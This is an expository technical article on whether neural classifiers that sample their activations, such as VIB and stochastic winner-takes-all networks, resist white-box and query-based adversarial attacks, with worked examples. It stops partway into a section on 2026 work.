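# Neural networks that sample their activations: can attackers learn and exploit the sampling distribution?

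## What does it mean to attack a classifier that samples its activations?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's output. In an ordinary network, the same image always produces the same activations and so the same answer. Some researchers have built networks in which a layer draws its activations at random from a distribution learned in training, and have claimed that these networks are harder to fool on purpose. Judging this claim requires knowing how people fool ordinary networks.

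### Attacks on an ordinary network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small allowed distance, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers most often measure this distance, called ε (epsilon), as the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is 0.3. The digits tolerate a larger change because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank paper.

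These distances are disputed conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors detect them almost every time. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the set-up matches real threats poorly, but they expect a classifier that fails under it to fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems a good enough reason to keep it as a test.

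Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a weighted sum to explain why such a small change can matter in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit adds up *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·*m*·*n*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum can move by about 96 times the average weight size, although no single pixel changes much.

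To find such a change, the attacker turns the machinery of training around. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and adjusts the network's weights to bring it down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's task as a maximisation. For an image *x* with correct class *y*, a network *f* and a loss *L*, it is

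$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'),y).$$

The cheapest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

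With ε at 0.25, this single step raised the error rate of a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9%. But a deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient describes it well only near the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps. After each step, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the allowed distance, then recomputes the gradient. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. They also trained networks on the examples that PGD produced. This method, called adversarial training, remains the standard of comparison for other defences.

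A careless evaluator, or one who hopes the defence works, can still choose PGD's settings badly, especially the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that evaluators don't have to choose these settings. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

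Such a test measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing the exact share that would survive every permitted change is intractable in general. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on that share. A better attack can lower it, and no attack can show that the true share is as high. The bound can be very loose. For one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tables, robust accuracy was 89% under PGD with the usual loss and 0% under PGD with their alternative loss. For comparison, the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 67% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 92% accuracy on unaltered images.

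All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and every parameter. The assumption follows an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. For a random classifier, the attacker also knows the distribution of the random numbers, but not the values the model will draw next. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep freshly drawn random numbers secret, because the defender can replace them at will and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system.

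### Where the randomness sits

*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) defines a stochastic classifier as a function *f*(*x*, θ) of the input *x* and a set of random values θ. A draw is one realisation of all the random values in the network. These values can enter the network in three places, and the definition does not specify which.

Randomness can enter at the input. Xie and colleagues (2018) randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Randomised smoothing also works this way, adding random noise to many copies of the image, classifying each one and returning the most common answer.

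Randomness can also enter through the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so each draw, made independently of the image, gives a slightly different network.

These classifiers have randomness in their activations. A sampling layer uses the image to compute the parameters of a distribution *q*(*z*|*x*), called the latent posterior, and draws its activations *z* from it. The defender controls the random numbers used in the draw, but an attacker who changes the image can still change the distribution, and therefore the probabilities of the activations that the rest of the network receives.

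Wherever the randomness sits, a user who wants one answer has to combine the draws somehow. Däubener and Fischer take the expected output, the mean prediction, and choose the class with the highest probability in it. Nobody can usually compute the expectation exactly, so in practice one averages a finite number *S* of draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(x,\theta)] \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x,\theta_s).$$

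With small *S* the average is itself noticeably random, and two users who submit the same image may get different classes.

### When is an input adversarial?

An attack on an ordinary network either succeeds or fails on a given image. If the network samples its activations, it might misclassify an image altered within the allowed distance on 30% of draws. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on what the attacker needs.

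An attacker may need only one error. Someone trying to get a malicious file past a filter, for example, may be able to resubmit it, with no new computation between tries, until the filter makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *N* answers are all right with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For the image above, where *p* = 0.7, that probability is 17% after five tries and less than 3% after ten.

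One could also require the classifier to be wrong on most draws, and by that standard the image is not adversarial. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied a much stricter version of this standard to its own attacks. In some tests, it counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Our image would pass that test about six times in a million.

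The third possibility is to ask whether the mean prediction is wrong. Knowing that 30% of draws are wrong isn't enough to answer this, because the mean also depends on how confident the classifier is on each draw. In a problem with two classes, if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the draws it gets right and 0.1 on the others, the mean is 0.66 and the mean prediction is correct. If those probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05 instead, the mean is 0.40 and the mean prediction is wrong, even though 70% of draws are still right.

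Another convention gives each image a score instead of counting it as right or wrong. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines the loss on an image as the probability of misclassification, which the attacker tries to maximise. An image misclassified on 30% of draws then counts as three tenths of an error. A test set made up entirely of such images would have a robust accuracy of 70% by this score, 100% by a majority vote over very many draws, and below 3% against an attacker with ten tries. Croce and colleagues kept randomised classifiers off the RobustBench leaderboard, partly because robust accuracy is defined differently for them.

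A defender can remove the ambiguity by making the random draws once and reusing them for every input. Lucas and colleagues did this with randomised smoothing. Under repeated submissions, accuracy stayed level when the noise was fixed but declined when it was random, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows theoretically that a majority vote over enough draws, all made in advance, yields a deterministic classifier whose adversarial loss stays close to that of the random original. But fixing the draws gives up the unpredictability that was supposed to protect the classifier.

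### The hope and the suspicion

Defenders hoped that unpredictability would make these classifiers much harder to attack. An attacker computes a gradient using one random draw of the activations. The classifier makes a new draw when it processes the altered image, so a change that would have fooled it on the first draw may fail on the second. This should weaken PGD even more than FGSM, since each PGD step would use a different draw. Raff and colleagues (2019), in a passage that Lucas and colleagues quote, recommended randomness as a way to build "a decision process that the adversary can not trivially circumvent".

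Some theory also supported the defenders. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) used a game-theoretic model of attack and defence to prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier performs better. Their own randomised classifier kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack adapted to it, against 42% for adversarial training. But the theorem proves only that a better randomised classifier exists, and gives no reason to think that a particular network with a sampled layer is one.

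The random draws may interfere with the attack while leaving the network as fragile as before. This would be gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. Gradient masking can also occur without randomness. Croce and Hein describe a deterministic CIFAR-10 network so confident that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero. PGD with the usual loss therefore had no useful gradient and left a robust accuracy of about 80%. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, restored the gradients, and the full AutoAttack suite reduced robust accuracy to 40%.

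Athalye and colleagues were the first to test this suspicion systematically. They examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two of the six used random draws: the resizing defence of Xie and colleagues, and stochastic activation pruning, which switches off a random selection of activations in each layer. The paper that introduced the pruning defence had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws before every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a distance of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. Accuracy was still below 10% under the ten-out-of-ten standard, so the network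 misclassified most of the attacked images consistently rather than occasionally.

They also listed signs of masking, including FGSM doing better than an iterative attack and a gradient-free attack doing better than a gradient-based one. The second check is of little use on random classifiers because, as Carlini and colleagues warned, the random draws hinder gradient-free attacks too. On one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 79% under Square Attack but 46% under the full suite, with its gradients averaged over 20 draws. An evaluator who saw the gradient-free attack fail might well have taken that as confirmation that the defence worked.

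Stochastic activation pruning is the closest of these cases to the classifiers with learned latent layers, and attacks broke it completely. But it uses a fixed rule, based on the activations' size, to choose which ones to switch off, and it is added to an already trained network. In the classifiers with latent layers, the network learns the latent posterior, and training could in principle shape it so that small changes to the image matter less on every draw. We can't infer from the failure of pruning whether training does this.

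## How does a layer learn a distribution over its activations and sample from it?

Unlike stochastic activation pruning, a classifier with a latent layer learns how random each activation should be for each image. Sampling from the latent posterior means drawing numbers from bell curves in a Gaussian layer, or choosing one unit from a small group in a categorical layer.

Either kind of draw interferes with training. To adjust a weight, the training program works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, to compute how a small change in the weight would alter the loss. A randomly drawn number has no obvious derivative with respect to the parameters of its distribution, so the calculation stops there. An attacker who wants the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels faces the same obstacle, and can use the techniques that designers invented for training to get around it.

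### Gaussian layers

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, built a Gaussian layer into the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a random code and then reconstructs the data from it. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, put the same layer into a classifier, known as VIB. Its first part, the encoder, computes two numbers for each latent activation: a mean μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*). The layer then draws a noise value η (eta) from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

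$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\eta.$$

If the encoder outputs a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a noise value of −0.8 gives an activation of 1.1, and a noise value of 0.4 gives 1.7.

Writing the draw this way is called reparameterisation. It turns a random activation into a differentiable function of the input and of noise that does not depend on the input. Once η has a value, nothing random remains in the formula, and the chain rule applies as it would in any other layer:

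$$\nabla_x z = \nabla_x \mu(x) + \eta\,\nabla_x \sigma(x).$$

The gradient from one draw is noisy but correct on average. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per training image was enough if each training step averaged over a batch of about 100 images.

For the MNIST digits, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 512 outputs. Half of the outputs were the means of 256 latent activations. Each remaining output *a* was converted to a standard deviation by log(1 + *e*<sup>*a*−5</sup>), which keeps the standard deviations positive and makes them small, around 0.007, at the start of training. A decoder took the 256 sampled values and computed a weighted sum for each of the ten digits. It converted these sums into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each sum and divides the result by the total of the exponentials.

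### What the VIB objective rewards

Noise in the activations mostly makes a network's answers worse, so training on classification loss alone pushes the network to remove it. When Alemi and colleagues trained without any penalty, the standard deviations shrank towards zero and the network became nearly deterministic. The objective therefore has to penalize small standard deviations.

They took the penalty from the information bottleneck, an idea that Naftali Tishby and colleagues had proposed in 1999. The aim is a representation *Z* that reveals as much as possible about the label *Y* and as little as possible about the input *X*:

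$$\max\; I(Z,Y) - \beta\, I(Z,X).$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable tells you about another, usually in bits. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a deep network on images, so Alemi and colleagues replaced both with bounds. For the first, they used the decoder's probabilities *p*(*y*|*z*) in place of the true probabilities of the labels given *z*, which can only lower the value. For the second, they replaced the overall distribution of *z* across all images with a fixed one, *r*(*z*), in which every activation follows the standard bell curve. This can only raise the value. With *q*(*z*|*x*) for the latent posterior, the loss to minimise on one training image is

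$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(y|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over draws. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution for this image lies from the one that all images share. For Gaussian activations it has an exact formula:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

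An activation with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty and gives the decoder no information about the image. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2 units, and also cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to 3.8. Training will favor such values only where they reduce the classification loss by more than β times the penalty.

β therefore sets the price of information. On MNIST, a β of 0.001 gave an error rate of 1.13%, against 1.38% for a comparable deterministic network. Once β rose above about 0.01, the error rate shot up, because the layer passed on less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues reached their best accuracy, 80.12%, with β at 0.01 and an estimated 45 bits per image. With β at zero, the layer carried over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%.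 So the classifier can discard nearly everything about a photograph and lose no accuracy by it.

Alemi and colleagues expected this to help against attacks, since such a noisy layer should block small, idiosyncratic changes to an image. Their own attacks seemed to confirm it. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) later concluded that gradient masking had probably inflated the results.

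### Sampling a winner

A stochastic local winner-takes-all (LWTA) layer samples which of several competing units wins, rather than sampling a number. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) proposed such layers as a defence, citing evidence from neuroscience that nearby neurons compete and that the outcome varies even when the stimulus stays the same. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) then combined them with adversarial training on PGD examples.

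In an ordinary layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, most often one that sets negative values to zero. An LWTA layer has no such function. It arranges its units in blocks of *U* units, and each block goes through the same steps. First, every unit *u* computes its weighted sum, or response, *h*<sub>*u*</sub>. The softmax function turns the responses into winning probabilities:

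$$\pi_u = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_{v=1}^{U} e^{h_v}}.$$

The block then draws one winner according to these probabilities. The winner passes its response to the next layer and the other units pass zero. Each unit therefore outputs ξ<sub>*u*</sub>*h*<sub>*u*</sub>, where ξ<sub>*u*</sub> is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest.

In a block of two units with responses (1, 0), the units' winning probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The block outputs (1, 0) if the first unit wins and (0, 0) if the second wins, because the second unit's response is zero. The same responses determine both the winning probabilities and the values passed on, whereas a VIB encoder computes the centre and spread of each activation separately.

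The size of the responses also determines how random the block is. With responses (10, 0), the first unit would win more than 99.99% of the time, and the block would be deterministic for all practical purposes. As in VIB, the objective contains a term that discourages this. It is an evidence lower bound, which training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q(\xi|x)}\big[\log p(y|x,\xi)\big]-\sum_{b}\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\xi_b|x)\,\|\,p(\xi_b)\big],\qquad p(\xi_{b,u}=1)=\frac{1}{U}.$$

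The first term is the log-probability of the correct class, averaged over draws of the winners. The second compares the winning probabilities in each block *b* with a uniform prior, under which every unit is equally likely to win. The expression never exceeds the "evidence", which is the log-probability the network would assign to the correct class if its winners came from this prior.

For our block, the penalty is 0.11. It would be zero if both units were equally likely to win, and it approaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.69, as one unit becomes certain to win. The Gaussian penalty has no maximum and grows without limit as a standard deviation approaches zero. An LWTA network can therefore make a block deterministic if doing so improves the classification term enough to outweigh the bounded penalty. The weight on this penalty is fixed at one, whereas VIB has an adjustable β.

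In convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, the competing units are whole grids of responses called feature maps. In their earlier paper, Panousis and colleagues drew one winning map per block. In their later paper, they drew a winner separately at each position, so a block with 32-by-32 maps makes 1,024 choices per image instead of one.

### Making the choice differentiable

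A program can separate the noise from the responses here too. For each unit, it draws a number *V* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes *g* = −log(−log *V*), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It adds *g* to the logarithm of the unit's winning probability and picks the unit with the largest sum. This procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, selects each unit with exactly its winning probability.

Suppose the noise values for our two units are 0.2 and 1.5. The logarithms of their probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269, are −0.313 and −1.313, so the sums are −0.113 and 0.187. The second unit is selected because its sum is larger, even though its probability is lower.

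The noise no longer depends on the input, but the choice still has no useful derivative. If the first response rises from 1 to 1.29, its winning probability increases smoothly from 0.731 to 0.784, but with this particular noise the second unit still wins. At 1.3 the two sums are equal, and above that the first unit wins. The derivative of the choice is therefore zero everywhere except at the tie, where it does not exist. A training program that relied on it would get no signal that raising the first response makes the first unit more likely to win.

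Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, independently found the same way round this. They kept the Gumbel noise but replaced the step that picks the largest sum with a softmax:

$$\tilde\xi_u=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_u+g_u)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\log\pi_v+g_v)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a relaxed draw, in which every unit receives a share of the win and the shares add up to one. The temperature τ controls how even the shares are. In our example, the shares are about (0.39, 0.61) at a temperature of 0.67 and about (0.05, 0.95) at 0.1. As τ approaches zero, they approach the hard choice (0, 1). The same unit has the largest share at every temperature. Maddison and colleagues proved that if the unit with the largest share is counted as the winner, each unit wins with exactly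 its original probability.

A relaxed block nevertheless computes a different function from a hard one. At a temperature of 0.67, the first unit loses but still passes on 39% of its response, so the block outputs (0.39, 0) instead of the (0, 0) it outputs with the hard draw.

Lowering the temperature narrows this gap but makes the gradients erratic. In a block of two units, a unit's share *s* grows with its lead over the other at a rate of *s*(1 − *s*)/τ. With our noise values, this rate is about 0.36 at a temperature of 0.67. At a temperature of 0.01, it is practically zero for the same noise values but about 25 for values that produce a near tie. Most draws would then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and a few would dominate it. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training without letting it reach zero. Mostafa and Cauwenberghs (2017),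 in *A learning framework for winner-take-all networks with stochastic synapses*, kept it well above zero for the same reason.

At any temperature above zero, the gradient is correct on average for the relaxed network but biased for the network with hard draws. The score-function estimator is unbiased. It multiplies the loss on each draw by the gradient of that draw's log-probability, so it doesn't need to differentiate the choice. But its estimates vary a lot between draws, and Jang and colleagues note that this variance grows with the number of random variables. They also describe a compromise, the straight-through version, which passes the hard choice forward and uses the relaxed draw only to compute gradients.

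Relaxation also complicates the lower bound. The KL term was defined for hard choices, and Maddison and colleagues warn that putting relaxed draws into the formulas for hard ones gives a quantity that is no longer a KL divergence and may no longer be a bound. To avoid this, they use the probability density of the relaxed draws for both the posterior and the prior. Panousis and colleagues seem to have done the same in their earlier paper, since they set separate temperatures for the prior (0.5) and the posterior (0.67).

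Maddison and colleagues also suggest, as a cautious rule, keeping the temperature below 1/(*U* − 1). Above this limit, relaxed units can end up at intermediate values that transmit more information than a hard choice could, and the network may then do worse once the choices become hard. The limit is 1 for blocks of two and 0.33 for blocks of four. Panousis and colleagues used 0.67 for both, which is above the limit for blocks of four. They reported no trouble with convergence, but their network could still have done worse with hard choices.

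### What happens at test time

Relaxed draws are normally used only in training. Jang and colleagues, Maddison and colleagues, and Mostafa and Cauwenberghs all switched to hard choices for evaluation, and both LWTA papers describe drawing winners directly from the trained posterior. Anyone who left the relaxation on at test time would be measuring a different classifier, in which losing units still pass on part of their responses.

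The number of draws varies more. Alemi and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over 12 draws in their attack experiments, and found that for good values of β a single draw did about as well on unaltered images. Panousis and colleagues used five draws in their earlier LWTA paper and saw no improvement from more. Their later paper allows any number, but they used a single draw in their experiments.

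The LWTA papers also differ in averaging the logits (the raw class scores before the softmax) instead of the probabilities, which can change the answer. Suppose that in a two-class problem, the correct class leads by 4 on one draw and trails by 1.5 on two others. Its average lead is 0.33, so averaging the logits gives the correct answer. But its probabilities on the three draws are 0.98, 0.18 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.45, so averaging the probabilities gives the wrong answer. A single very confident draw counts for more among logits, because probabilities cannot go above one.

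A layer can also skip sampling. A VIB classifier does this by setting every standard deviation to zero and giving the decoder only the means, which Alemi and colleagues call "mean mode". They reported that this made no noticeable difference to their results under attack, but when Korshunova and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments, sampling and mean mode gave different results. The two can differ because the decoder is not linear, so its output for the average activation need not equal its average output. An LWTA layer can avoid sampling by always letting the unit with the largest response win, and the earlier LWTA paper includes such networks for comparison.

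### An attacker can move the distribution

A latent posterior is a function of the image, so an attacker who changes the image changes the probabilities as well as the values. Suppose an attacker shifts the responses in our block from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6). The first unit's chance of winning falls from 0.731 to 0.450. Before the change, the block usually passed on a 1 from its first unit. Now it passes on either 0.4 from the first unit or 0.6 from the second, and the second is more likely. The attacker does this without predicting or controlling the noise. The 28% of noise values that lie between the two thresholds now make the second unit win instead of the first.

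The weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that the gap between two units' responses in a fully connected first layer on CIFAR-10 can change by about 96 times the average difference between their weights. Here the gap changes by 1.2, from a lead of 1 to a deficit of 0.2, so an average weight difference of 0.0125 is enough to produce the shift.

An attacker can cause errors in a Gaussian layer by shifting the mean of an activation or by raising its standard deviation. For example, suppose a decoder gives the right answer whenever a single activation is positive. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it is right on 93% of draws. If the attacker moves the mean to −0.5, that falls to 31%. If the attacker can't move the mean but can raise the standard deviation to 3, it falls to 69%, because the defender's own noise makes more draws negative.

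Panousis and colleagues looked for such movement in their earlier paper, comparing each class's average winning probabilities on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on images altered by PGD. They found essentially the same averages in a layer with blocks of two and concluded that the layer had learned patterns that PGD could not disturb. In a layer with blocks of four, the averages did change. The result for blocks of two is weaker evidence than it looks, because averages over a class can hide large shifts in opposite directions on individual images. Also, a PGD attack that fails to find a harmful change will leave the probabilities unchanged, even if a better attack could move them.

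An attacker has fewer options when the size of the noise is fixed. In randomised smoothing, the noise has the same spread for every image. Korshunova and colleagues also tested a relative of VIB, the conditional entropy bottleneck, in which every latent activation has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can still shift the means of these activations but cannot change their standard deviation.

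A posterior over weights is fixed in a stronger sense, since no image changes it. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that the reparameterised estimator also works for a network's parameters, so the same mathematics can produce either kind of posterior. The earlier LWTA network contains both kinds. It draws its winners from probabilities that depend on the image, and it also switches connections on and off at random, with probabilities that it learns in training and that are the same for every image.

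Even when the distribution of the weights is fixed, the distribution of the activations depends on the input. If a weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an input of 2 gives a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and an input of 3 gives one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. An attacker can therefore change the activation distribution by changing the input, without touching the weights. In a latent layer the dependence is more flexible, because the encoder can learn almost any relation between the image and the spread. Two nearly identical images might have almost the same posterior or very different ones. Neither the VIB objective nor the LWTA lower bound penalises very different posteriors for such images, since both are computed on the training images alone. In their later paper, Panousis and colleagues included altered images in the loss by training on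 PGD examples.

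## Can an attacker learn the sampling distribution?

An attacker must know how a latent posterior depends on the image to shift it deliberately. The difficulty of learning this depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker has the parameters. An attacker with less access might see the sampled activations for images of their choice, or only the classifier's answers. An attacker with the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its draws, could predict each draw exactly.

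### Attackers who can see inside the model

A white-box attacker doesn't need to learn the sampling distribution, because running a VIB encoder or an LWTA layer on an image gives the exact latent posterior for that image. If a network has several sampling layers, each later layer's distribution depends on the earlier draws, and there is usually no formula for the overall distribution. But the attacker can run a private copy of the network as often as they like and average gradients over those runs.

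Variational inference fits a manageable distribution to an exact Bayesian posterior that nobody can compute. The classifier samples from the fitted distribution, so an attacker doesn't need the exact posterior. Suppose the fitted distribution gives one unit a 0.731 chance of winning, and the exact posterior would give it 0.60. The network picks that unit with probability 0.731, so an attacker who used 0.60 would predict its behaviour less well.

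An attacker who sees activations but not parameters has to estimate the sampling distribution. In a Gaussian layer, the average of 100 draws for one image is typically within about a tenth of a standard deviation of the true mean. The attacker can learn the distribution of a first-layer LWTA block faster, because the winning unit passes on its response. If a block's responses are (0.4, 0.6), the attacker knows both after seeing each unit win once, and can then compute the winning probabilities exactly.

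This gives the distribution for only one image. To learn how it changes from image to image, the attacker can collect activations for many images and train their own encoder to predict the activations.

### What repeated answers cost

A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) assumes that such an attacker knows what kind of randomness the defender uses but not the numbers drawn. Later work on random defences makes much the same assumption. The attacker's obvious countermeasure is to submit the same image many times and average the outputs.

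Suppose each answer is a single label, and the classifier answers "cat" on 60% of draws for one image and on 59% for a slightly altered copy. The attacker wants to know which image has the lower rate. With *n* queries per image, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.24 + 0.24)/*n*, since *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.24 for both. For the difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

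$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.48}{0.01^2} = 19{,}200.$$

So the attacker needs about 19,200 queries per image to rank the two images correctly about 98% of the time. Computing a single gradient this way would take about 118 million queries, because the attacker would have to measure the slope for each of the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, using two altered copies per value.

The attacker needs fewer queries when the classifier's answers contain more information. If the classifier returns probabilities, and these vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same comparison takes 800 queries per image. If the classifier also averages 12 draws before answering, as Alemi and colleagues did with VIB, the comparison takes about 67. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) points out that in randomised smoothing, a defender who combines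 many draws for the user's benefit also gives the attacker a cleaner signal.

An attacker can't identify the latent posterior from the network's answers, no matter how many they collect. For example, doubling every latent activation and halving the decoder's weights would change the posterior but not the answers. The attacker doesn't need the posterior, though. To make the mean prediction wrong, they only need to know how it changes with the image.

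### Small probes and large ones

Qin and colleagues analysed a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to every submitted image. The attacker takes a small step μ in a random direction *u* and estimates the gradient from the change in the correct class's lead, *f*:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

The two answers contain separate noise, and dividing by a small μ magnifies it. Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of queries that is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)². The bound is about six times its noise-free value when the noise ν equals the probe size μ, and about 230 times when the noise is ten times the probe size.

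An attacker who knows this will use larger probes. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that even small input noise neutralises most query attacks. Qin and colleagues think such work overestimated the effect. They tested natural evolution strategies (NES), an attack that estimates gradients by probing in random directions, and found that it almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when probe and noise were both 0.01. But making the probes too large weakens the attack, because the loss is curved. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

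Square Attack avoids the division. It changes a square patch of the image and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks, so it needs only the sign of the difference. Large patches also produce large differences, which take far fewer labels to detect. Telling 0.60 from 0.50 takes about 200 labels per image instead of 19,200.

The same reasoning applies to noise inside the network. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the activations of chosen layers, without retraining the network. Let *r* be the size of the noise's effect on the loss divided by the size of the effect of the attacker's proposed change. If the loss is roughly linear, as they assume, the attacker misjudges a proposal with probability arctan(*r*)/π. This is 25% when the two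 effects are equal and never exceeds 50%. Averaging ten outputs per proposal divides *r* by about three and cuts the 25% to about 10%, but the attacker can then try only a tenth as many proposals with the same number of queries.

When queries are limited, averaging repeated outputs for the same input helps some attacks but not others. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on VGG19, a standard convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Averaging ten outputs reduced robust accuracy under Square Attack from 58.4% to 23.1%. Under NES, robust accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0%, so the attack lost more from taking fewer steps than it gained from less noisy outputs. Qin and colleagues found a similar contrast on ImageNet with the same query limit. Averaging ten outputs reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% but slightly raised that of NES, from 76.2%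 to 78.1%.

### The 2026 evidence

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes multiplying all the logits by one random factor for each query. This changes the confidence scores but never the top class. The paper compares this method with several other random defences, including the hidden-layer noise of Nguyen and colleagues, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05.

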